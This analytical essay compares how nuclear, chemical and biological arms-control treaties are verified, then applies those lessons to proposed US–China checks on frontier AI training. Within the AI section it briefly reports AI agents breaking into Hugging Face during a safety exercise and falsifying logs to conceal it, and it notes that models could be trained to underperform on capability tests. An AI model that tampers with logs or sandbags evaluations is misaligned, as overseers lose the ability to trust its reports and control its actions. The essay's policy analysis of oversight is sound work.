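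The spread of expertise alone does not explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. The biological treaty came before modern biotechnology. British officials believed in 1971 that ordinary microbiology was already too common for inspection to work, but ordinary chemistry was just as common in 1993, when the chemical treaty was signed.

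Expertise better explains how thin the checks are, since a field with many skilled people tends to have more plants than inspectors can visit often. But the size of the industry matters more here than the number of people who could make a weapon.

### Material

The American consultants who chose uranium as the point of control in 1946 expected that knowledge would spread but that bombs would still need uranium. The later cases support their view. The IAEA closed the South African case after accounting for the uranium, even though the bomb engineers still had their skills. It cannot close the Iranian case because it cannot find the uranium.

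If the scarcity of material determined how strong a treaty's checks are, the chemical treaty should have weak ones, since most of the ingredients are common. Defenders of this explanation could say that the strength of the checks depends instead on whether inspectors can measure the material. Inspectors can weigh mustard gas, but they gain little from counting bacteria, which regrow. This version correctly ranks the three treaties by the strength of their checks.

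This explanation was also adjusted to fit cases whose outcomes we already know, so it needs independent evidence. Iraq provides some, because UNSCOM made progress in investigating the country's biological weapons program once it could count growth media, which, like uranium, do not multiply.

Even so, states may still refuse inspectors when the material can be measured. Uranium was already measurable in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

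### Dual use

Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so calling a technology dual use explains little. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) split the idea into two measures. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian development overlap, where and how military and civilian users deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones.

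Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's range of uses and by the cost of each additional unit, because cheap technologies spread. They rate military and civilian integration separately.

Low distinguishability creates a detection problem, because inspectors have to look more closely to tell whether a state is cheating. High integration creates a disclosure problem, because inspectors who look closely will see things that the agreement does not cover. Someone checking a drone factory for armed drones could learn how the country makes its other drones, but someone checking a reactor learns little about its tanks. Combining the two measures gives four predictions:

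| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, with few technical obstacles (2 episodes) | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or on tightly limited inspections (16 episodes) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects: intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities (6 episodes) | "Dead zone": few agreements or none (5 episodes) |

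Vaynman and Volpe tested the predictions on 24 technologies, intended to cover every type of weapon or weapon platform that states have used in the modern era. Some technologies' ratings changed over time, so the study counts 29 episodes. They excluded components and general tools such as semiconductors and high-performance computers, most of which they would have rated as hard to distinguish and widely used. States had little reason to limit these through arms control anyway, so including them would have overstated the support for the theory.

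The best evidence comes from technologies whose rating changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and demanded inspections, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits that each could check with its own satellites. Those satellites had improved and relations had thawed, so distinguishability was not the only change. But Vaynman and Volpe point to an American intelligence estimate from 1971 that attributed the improvement to physical differences between the missiles and the space rockets.

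Military and civilian uses of satellites, by contrast, became harder to separate. In the 1960s, each superpower could usually tell what the other's satellites were for. Later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and both armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The last failure is hard to blame on bad relations alone, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of missile sites in 1987.

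#### Nuclear, chemical and biological technology

Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology as narrow in use, but its military and civilian uses as hard to tell apart. States therefore needed inspectors, and could accept them because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but did not mention a risk to other military secrets.

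Military and civilian uses of chemical technology are also hard to tell apart, and civilian industry uses chemicals everywhere. The article still groups chemical technology with nuclear technology because its military use is narrow, with special units having used the weapons for a few purposes. It puts biological technology since 1953 in the "dead zone", where technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

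In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same ratings: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. They explain the different outcomes by whose concerns prevailed. In chemistry, armed forces saw benefits in inspection, and companies in a mature, heavily regulized industry had relatively few secrets left to protect. In biology, companies with valuable new research strongly opposed inspections. This is a plausible account of why the biological protocol failed in 2001, but nobody could have predicted from distinguishability and integration alone which treaty would get inspectors.

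How Vaynman and Volpe classify the 1972 treaty also depends on their starting date of 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. They write that genetic engineering made biotechnology so widely used, and they date its rapid growth from 1973. If they had started the period then, the treaty would cover a technology that was narrow in use and whose military and civilian uses were hard to distinguish. For such technologies they expect intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities, but the treaty bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspections. The earlier date is defensible, because companies were already mass-producing antibiotics in the 1940s. Vaynman and Volpe themselves rate the treaty as only "moderate" support for their theory and accept that politics played a part, including an American belief that the Soviet Union had little to gain by cheating.

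Ratings of how easily military and civilian uses can be told apart depend a lot on who makes them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, rates nuclear technology as "separable", citing enrichment, while Vaynman and Volpe rate it as hard to distinguish. Both ratings are defensible, because uranium enriched to 90 per cent is easy to tell from reactor fuel, but the plant that made it may be hard to tell from a civilian one. The paper also puts chemical and biological weapons in a single column, with facilities that inspectors can observe, so it cannot explain why only one of the two treaties has inspectors.

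#### Is integration just the spread of expertise?

When the whole economy uses a technology, many workers understand it, so integration and the spread of expertise usually increase together. According to Vaynman and Volpe, American negotiators who opposed the biological protocol complained that relevant equipment had spread to "almost every corner of the world", which could be read as a complaint about either integration or expertise.

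The two ideas describe different obstacles, however. Widespread expertise leaves inspectors with too many possible cheats to watch, while wide integration means that they see too much when they visit an honest state. Satellites help separate the two, because in the 1980s few countries could build and launch them but armed forces and businesses in many countries relied on them. The talks failed even though the experts were concentrated in a few places, as we would expect if integration were the obstacle. Chemical weapons are the reverse case, because the skills were widespread but the military use was narrow, and states agreed to inspections.

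Integration therefore can't be reduced to expertise. But expertise is also part of the theory through its effect on distinguishability, because how quickly a civilian plant can switch to making weapons depends partly on what its staff already know.

### Transparency against security

The disclosure problem comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), which argues that a deal must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states won't make a deal, even when both would save money by making one.

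In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other watches. With a discount for future payoffs left out, a deal that relies only on the watcher's own intelligence can hold if:

**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k**

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the combined amount the deal saves the two sides, which the watcher can offer as a reward and withdraw as a punishment. G is what the cheat gains by becoming armed, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the temptation.

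With invented values of S = 20, G = 50, k = 1 and λ = 10 per cent, the condition becomes:

**2 + 18τ ≥ 4, so τ must be at least 11 per cent**

If satellites and spies would catch only 5 per cent of attempts to cheat, the deal fails. Inspectors might catch 30 per cent, but they might also identify military targets for their own governments. The inspected state will refuse inspections that would leave it too exposed.

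Coe and Vaynman do not treat expertise as a separate factor, but it seems to belong in the formula's λ, because a state with skilled people is more likely to succeed in secret. If λ rises to 30 per cent and the other values stay the same, the watcher has to detect at least 57 per cent of attempts instead of 11 per cent. Skill can therefore make a deal much harder to verify without making inspection impossible. A ready supply of fissile material would raise λ in the same way, so the model does not distinguish a shortage of experts from a shortage of material.

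Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in Iraq, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its weaknesses, while France wanted them so it could watch Germany. The great powers' most successful agreement in that period covered the building of large warships, which spies could count. In Iraq, they argue, the government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. This explanation fits the last years of the inspections better than the early ones, when Iraq did have a biological programme to hide. Iran has more recently voiced the same fear, complaining that inspections provided cover for air strikes.

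### Politics

Some scholars think these theories start with the wrong question. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an article from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how they would verify it. Replying to a related argument about domestic politics, Coe and Vaynman say that hawks can block agreements only because the monitoring that would satisfy them is usually more than the other side can safely accept.

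The cases contain good evidence that politics explains some of the differences. The Soviet Union refused mandatory challenge inspections for chemical weapons in 1984 and accepted them in 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between, while chemistry and the number of Soviet chemists had not changed. In Syria, after a change of government, inspectors found weapons in 2026 that they had failed to find for a decade under the same treaty.

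Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre have tried to put numbers on the question. Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- the depth of inspectors' access
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- provisions for states' own monitoring, such as satellites
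- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

They gave most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and an online tool lets users choose other weights. Some of the scores are:

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
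| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points more than those on low-risk weapons, but with many exceptions. Miars and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the politics of the negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, had equal reason and equal power to demand strict checks of each other.

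Their scores do not test that explanation, because none of the six variables measures political conditions. They attribute to politics whatever danger does not explain, but scarce material or disclosure problems could account for some of it. They also attribute the 2015 Iran deal to "political symmetry", although it was an agreement between one country and six more powerful ones. The ranking also has oddities, such as placing the Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers go anywhere on the continent at any time, below the biological treaty, which has no inspectors. The project came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, so it is better treated as a first attempt than as a settled measurement.

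In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues, a second team at the workshop, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues attribute the 1990s peak to a brief period when adversaries felt vulnerable and trusted each other enough to act.

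This could explain the difference between the chemical and biological treaties without any appeal to expertise or material, since states finished the chemical treaty during that period and the biological one twenty years earlier. But they also spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a biological protocol, and failed. The politics of the early 1970s also didn't rule out inspectors in general, since the IAEA already had them.

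### What the cases favour

No explanation fits every case:

| Case | Expertise | Material | Dual use | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accounting continues as skills spread | Against | For | For | Unclear |
| Biological treaty has no inspectors, 1972 | For | For | Mixed | For |
| Chemical treaty has inspectors, 1993 | Against | Against, unless measurability is what counts | For, once we know that industry agreed | For |
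| Biological protocol fails, 2001 | For | For | For | For |
| South African case closes with the engineers still at work | Against | For | Unclear | For |
| Libyan nuclear case closes after a voluntary declaration | Unclear | For | Unclear | For |
| In Iraq, biology is harder to settle than nuclear work | For | For | Unclear | Against |
| Syrian inspections succeed after 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | For |

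This comparison leaves out the grants to former Soviet scientists because they were not a way of verifying an agreement. The grants show that governments worried about individual experts, but Russia accepted the programme for the money and left when it no longer needed the funding, which supports the political explanation.

Inspectors in Iraq had similar powers in each field and faced the same government, yet they established more about uranium than about bacteria. This is the strongest evidence that politics cannot explain all the differences, and Syria is the strongest evidence that technology cannot either. The two cases suggest that politics mostly determines whether inspectors get in, while the material determines how much they can establish once they are inside. Expertise is the weakest of the four explanations, because most of the cases that support it support the material explanation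 equally well, and the chemical treaty is strong evidence against it.

This ranking is tentative because it rests on only three treaties. If each explanation is reduced to a yes-or-no factor, the four factors can combine in 16 ways, and the treaties cover at most three of them. The factors also tend to occur together, so all four explanations predict the strict nuclear regime. The treaties are also not independent of one another, since the chemical negotiators had seen the biological treaty fail to stop the Soviet programme.

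Vaynman and Volpe collected a larger sample, 29 episodes, but rated them only for distinguishability and integration. Someone could rate the same episodes for how many people had the skills to build the technology and how scarce its inputs were, ideally without knowing which episodes ended in agreement. The most useful cases would be technologies that few people can build but that need only common materials, because the expertise and material explanations predict different outcomes for them.

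## Frontier AI: scarce chips, mobile experts and models that can be copied

In Iraq, inspectors established more about uranium than about bacteria, partly because bacteria multiply and uranium does not. Frontier AI resembles both in some ways. Companies train a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to set its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The chips are scarce and bulky, like the inputs to a nuclear programme. The weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it, much as bacteria can be grown from a sample.

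### Counting chips

People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually point to chips. A few companies hold near-monopolies in the chip supply chain, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with two Berkeley professors who want to pause training. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. Skilled people cannot train a frontier model without chips, just as South Africa's bomb engineers could not have built a bomb without uranium.

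*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could count the chips. Owners would tell a central registry which chips they have and where they keep them, and would update it after every sale. Baker and Shavit had each discussed such a registry in 2023. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The IAEA similarly verifies an initial inventory and then relies on seals and cameras.

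Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because companies are learning to spread one training run over several sites. They suggest registering any data centre that uses more than one megawatt, which is enough to run about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has thousands or tens of thousands of data centres that large, whereas IAEA safeguards cover about 1,300 facilities.

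Chips are in some ways easier to count than plutonium, because they are separate objects, like the fuel assemblies at a power reactor. But inspectors who find every chip in place still don't know what the chips have been doing. Plutonium in a sealed store does nothing, while a data centre runs its chips day and night, mostly for legal purposes. Inspectors would therefore have to account for working time as well:

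**unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work**

Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips, which provide 876 million chip-hours a year, and inspectors can establish how it used them with an uncertainty of 1 per cent. With the false-alarm rate that the IAEA accepts for plutonium, the smallest hidden use they could reliably detect would be:

**3.3 × 1% × 876 million ≈ 29 million chip-hours**

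A banned run on 5,000 chips for three months would use about 11 million chip-hours, so it would raise an alarm only about one time in three. As with plutonium, detection is easier at smaller sites.

A company can also get more work out of each chip than inspectors expect. If inspectors assume that chips run at 40 per cent of their theoretical maximum and the company reaches 50 per cent, it has a quarter more computing power than they estimate. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume very high efficiency and help honest companies reach it.

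Inspectors could use three technical methods to check what chips have done. Features built into the chips could record their activity, separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs such as electricity use. Inspectors could then rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The most precise checks might need a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Engineers have yet to build or properly test much of this equipment.

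Electricity records helped inspectors in South Africa, and they may help with AI too. The South African plant mainly enriched uranium, so heavy power use meant enrichment. A data centre can use the same amount of power for many kinds of work, but the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* cites early results suggesting that patterns of power use can distinguish training from other computing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone would work against a government that was trying to disguise its power use.

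A limit on training would also go out of date. The IAEA can keep its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg because the physics of a bomb does not change, but AI researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same computing power. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take 1,000 in five years. States would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres.

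A chip's location does not show who is using it, because companies rent out chips over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China also makes its own chips, which Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks are probably many years behind. But a registry that left out Chinese factories would miss more computing power as those factories caught up.

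In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that, for perhaps ten years, factories make only "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but cannot efficiently train new ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to Nautilus. Inspectors would have much less to find out about each new chip, because its design would limit its use. The millions of chips already in data centres could still train models, so somebody would have to keep track of them.

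### The comparison with biology

Like biotechnology, AI is widely used, and permitted work is hard to tell from banned work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. By Vaynman and Volpe's measures, most advanced computing would fall into the same "dead zone" as biotechnology.

Inspectors also have to decide what makes a model dangerous. At a chemical plant they can test for a listed substance, but an AI inspector would have to test what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature. Developers could train a model to do badly on the tests, and inspectors might miss an ability if they did not prompt the model in the right way.

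AI researchers' skills are not much easier to contain than biologists'. Few people could lead the training of a frontier model, but many more have relevant expertise, and those who change employers take what they know with them. However, a microbiologist can grow bacteria with cheap apparatus, while an AI researcher needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model. This difference would shrink if new methods greatly reduced the number of chips needed.

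Nuclear specialists also object to the nuclear comparison. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticises AI researchers for confusing two kinds of verification: IAEA safeguards, which check that civilian nuclear work stays civilian, and arms control verification, in which rivals that already have the weapons check one another. A chip registry resembles safeguards, but checking a limit on American and Chinese training runs would be arms control verification. The NPT is a poor guide to that, because it never required the five recognised nuclear powers to accept full safeguards, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover the leading powers first.

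### Inspections that reveal too much

An article in War on the Rocks places frontier AI between missiles in silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology. It considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. The agreement would give each country warning of what the other was doing, without stopping either from training models.

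To check a declaration, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. They could also learn from the answers how fast the country can expand its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A rival can work out a laboratory's schedule from even a narrow set of figures by combining them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and publications. It can also keep the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

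The chemical treaty limits this problem by restricting what laboratories can test for. Inspections of AI would need an equivalent restriction, and the inspected state would need a way to confirm what inspectors had collected and kept. The War on the Rocks article says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a government. Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler precaution of building AI data centres away from military sites and other computing. That would help with new data centres, but many existing ones serve several kinds of customer.

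Better technology may not settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

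Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a new organisation modelled on the OPCW could verify an AI agreement. It would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and inspect the largest sites. An unusual pattern in the data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This addresses the main reason states have never used challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. But states would have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual, and those with more to hide would want a high threshold.

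Their case for an international body rests on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an organisation 47.4 per cent of the time, while treaties between two countries did so only 4.9 per cent of the time. In an agreement between only the United States and China, each side would therefore be more likely to inspect the other. The Lowy Institute suggests that countries without frontier AI companies, such as Australia, could help to verify a wider agreement, because they have no such companies to favour and would gain less from a rival's secrets. It admits that China would be unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

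### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory cannot reveal the copying the way it can reveal that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a store.

Nuclear weapons have no real counterpart to a copied model. A thief with a bomb design still needs fissile material and people with the tacit knowledge to build the bomb. Someone with a copy of a model doesn't need the specialists and thousands of chips it took to train it, because the weights already contain the result of that work. A stolen bacterial culture is closer, since it can also multiply, but turning it into a weapon still takes skill.

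A copied model still needs chips to run. Scher and Thiergart think controlling its use would be very difficult but perhaps possible if it needed more than about 64 advanced chips. They consider control infeasible if it could run on ordinary computers.

The alternative is to stop the file from leaving, and a limit on how fast data can leave a site would help. A thief could copy a one-terabyte file in about two and a quarter hours at a gigabit per second, but would need about 93 days at a megabit per second. A slow connection could still carry many answers to users' questions, because they take up so little space. Scher and Thiergart propose similar limits on the links between groups of, for example, 128 chips, to make it hard to use several groups together for a large training run.

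Companies already have reasons to protect their models. Anthropic now trains sensitive ones on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But an agreement would also have to stop a company's own government, which may control the guards and the network, from secretly copying the model. Once someone publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

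The best comparison therefore depends on what an agreement restricts:

| Measure | Training a frontier model | Using a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Thousands with experience, perhaps a few hundred leaders | More ordinary engineering skills |
| Physical inputs | Thousands of scarce chips for weeks or months | Far fewer chips, sometimes an ordinary computer |
| Telling permitted from banned work | Hard without records of what the chips did | Hard, because one model has many uses |
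| Unrelated secrets an inspector might see | Many | Many |
| Copying | Nobody can copy a chip like a file | Anyone with the file can copy it |
| Closest precedent | Nuclear, with chemical-style limits on access | Biological |

### What employees could reveal

Inspectors can question the people who work with the chips to learn some of what chip records don't show. Baker and colleagues list who would be likely to know about each kind of violation, and the officials who ordered it would know in every case.

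| Violation | Others likely to know |
|---|---|
| A false description of declared work | Researchers and engineers on the project |
| Secret work on a known cluster | The researchers involved, and the staff who manage the cluster |
| A hidden data centre | Builders, guards, suppliers of chips and power, and finance staff |

They propose three ways to reach these people. The first is a formal whistleblower programme, which could reveal any of the violations in the table. The government under inspection would regularly send employees to a nearby building that the inspectors controlled. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so officials could not tell who had reported something. An employee could use a computer to check her employer's declaration about her work, while representatives of both sides sat where they could not see the screen. The inspectors would receive only a digital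 fingerprint of the file, which they could use to confirm that the state had not given them a different version elsewhere.

To protect secrets, both sides would agree in advance on what inspectors could ask, and employees could not hand over models, data or code. To encourage reports, the programme might offer asylum or money. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to.

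This needs a lot of cooperation from the state under suspicion, which could leave people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, and check whether each person knows what someone in that job should know. An impostor might also report the deception, though this is less likely in a small, loyal group.

Interviews are meant to catch out employees who do not intend to reveal anything. Employees who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another about details. As in a whistleblower programme, the state has to make employees available, and an agreed list of questions is needed to protect secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose holding the interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing the employees' safety, which is hard to arrange, as UNMOVIC found in Iraq. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews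 more reliable, but they do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence needs no cooperation from the suspected state. Spies and intercepted messages could reveal any of the violations, including a hidden data centre whose staff would never appear on an official list. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to governments, which have decades of experience and have often alerted the IAEA to violations. A country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But the inspected state cannot control which secrets a spy takes, and other countries may have trouble checking the accuser's claims.

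Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a more direct method for domestic law. In an essay of 30 November 2026, he called for independent assessors to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, UA.News reports. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, although smaller research would continue. An assessor inside the company could check whether it was keeping to the delay. A foreign assessor with the same access would see most of the company's secrets, so neither the United States nor China is likely to accept one from the other.

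### What the feasibility ratings mean

Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. They say that such methods are likely to be effective and have strong precedents. Some of their ratings are:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Registry of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
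| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Keeping weights in their data centre | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Models that will not help to break treaties | Medium | "1–100? years" |

"High" means that they know of no major technological obstacle. They assume that governments want an agreement as badly as the United States wanted to act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they call their assumptions "very optimistic". They made these preliminary ratings quickly and have low confidence in most of them.

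Interviews need no new technology, so a high rating is reasonable on that definition, though it does not mean that interviews would reveal a violation. A high rating is harder to justify for whistleblower programmes, because Scher and Thiergart want reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Baker and colleagues also think these methods could be ready quickly, but say it is unclear how effective they would be. South African and Soviet weapons staff stayed silent for a long time, which supports that caution.

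### AI systems as researchers and witnesses

AI systems now do some of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, by the company's own rating. A government that wanted to keep a project secret could use such systems to involve fewer people, although the figure does not mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers.

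Some people would still have to know about a hidden site. Baker and colleagues expect humans to remain as leaders, supervisors and the staff who build and maintain data centres. These people could reveal that the site exists, but an electrician, for example, cannot say whether a training run broke a limit.

The AI systems could leave written evidence, because computers can store their instructions, code and results. Inspectors could use these logs much as they used the enrichment plant's records in South Africa, and Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring developers to keep the logs. The logs would be less trustworthy if people or AI systems could alter them. In 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Inspectors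 would want copies that neither the developer nor its AI systems could change.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that states could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating state could remove that behaviour, but whoever removed it would become another potential witness.

AI might help the inspectors as well. An AI auditor could examine a company's code and then have its memory wiped, which nobody can do to a human inspector. That could reduce the risk to trade secrets, but only if both governments trusted the auditor, and each would have reason to worry that the other had trained it to overlook something.

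### Who would do the inspecting

Inspectors need many of the same skills as the people they inspect, so pay could make AI inspectors hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives than AI engineers do. The American consultants of 1946 also expected trouble recruiting inspectors, but more because of the tedium than the pay.

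Governments could afford to pay inspectors more. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, far less than the $81.3 billion that Anthropic alone raised when it listed its shares in November 2026. Conflicts of interest may be a harder problem than pay. An inspector who came from one AI company and hoped to work for another would have reasons to please the industry, and she would take some knowledge of rivals' methods to her next job.

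Keeping AI inspectors' skills current would also be difficult. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years and already loses experienced staff as a result. A longer limit for AI inspectors would retain experience, but their knowledge could still go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work. Inspectors who only count chips would need less specialised knowledge than those who judge what a model can do, which is a practical reason to start with chips.

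### The diplomatic position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no known international agreement lets one country verify another's frontier AI work. The United States and China have held talks on AI but have announced no inspections, declarations of training runs or limits on computing power.

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the next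 meeting would happen by November.

The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that the incident channel would work only if each government first made its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. A government could leave out anything embarrassing and nobody would check, as with the annual forms under the biological convention.

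Before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could later help inspectors, because both sides would need to accept the same measurements. After the meeting, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Around the same time, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

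Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said more generally that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

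Such a rule would be very hard to verify even if the governments wrote it down. Inspectors would have no material to count, and an officer who approves whatever a machine recommends can leave the same record as one who thinks about each decision.
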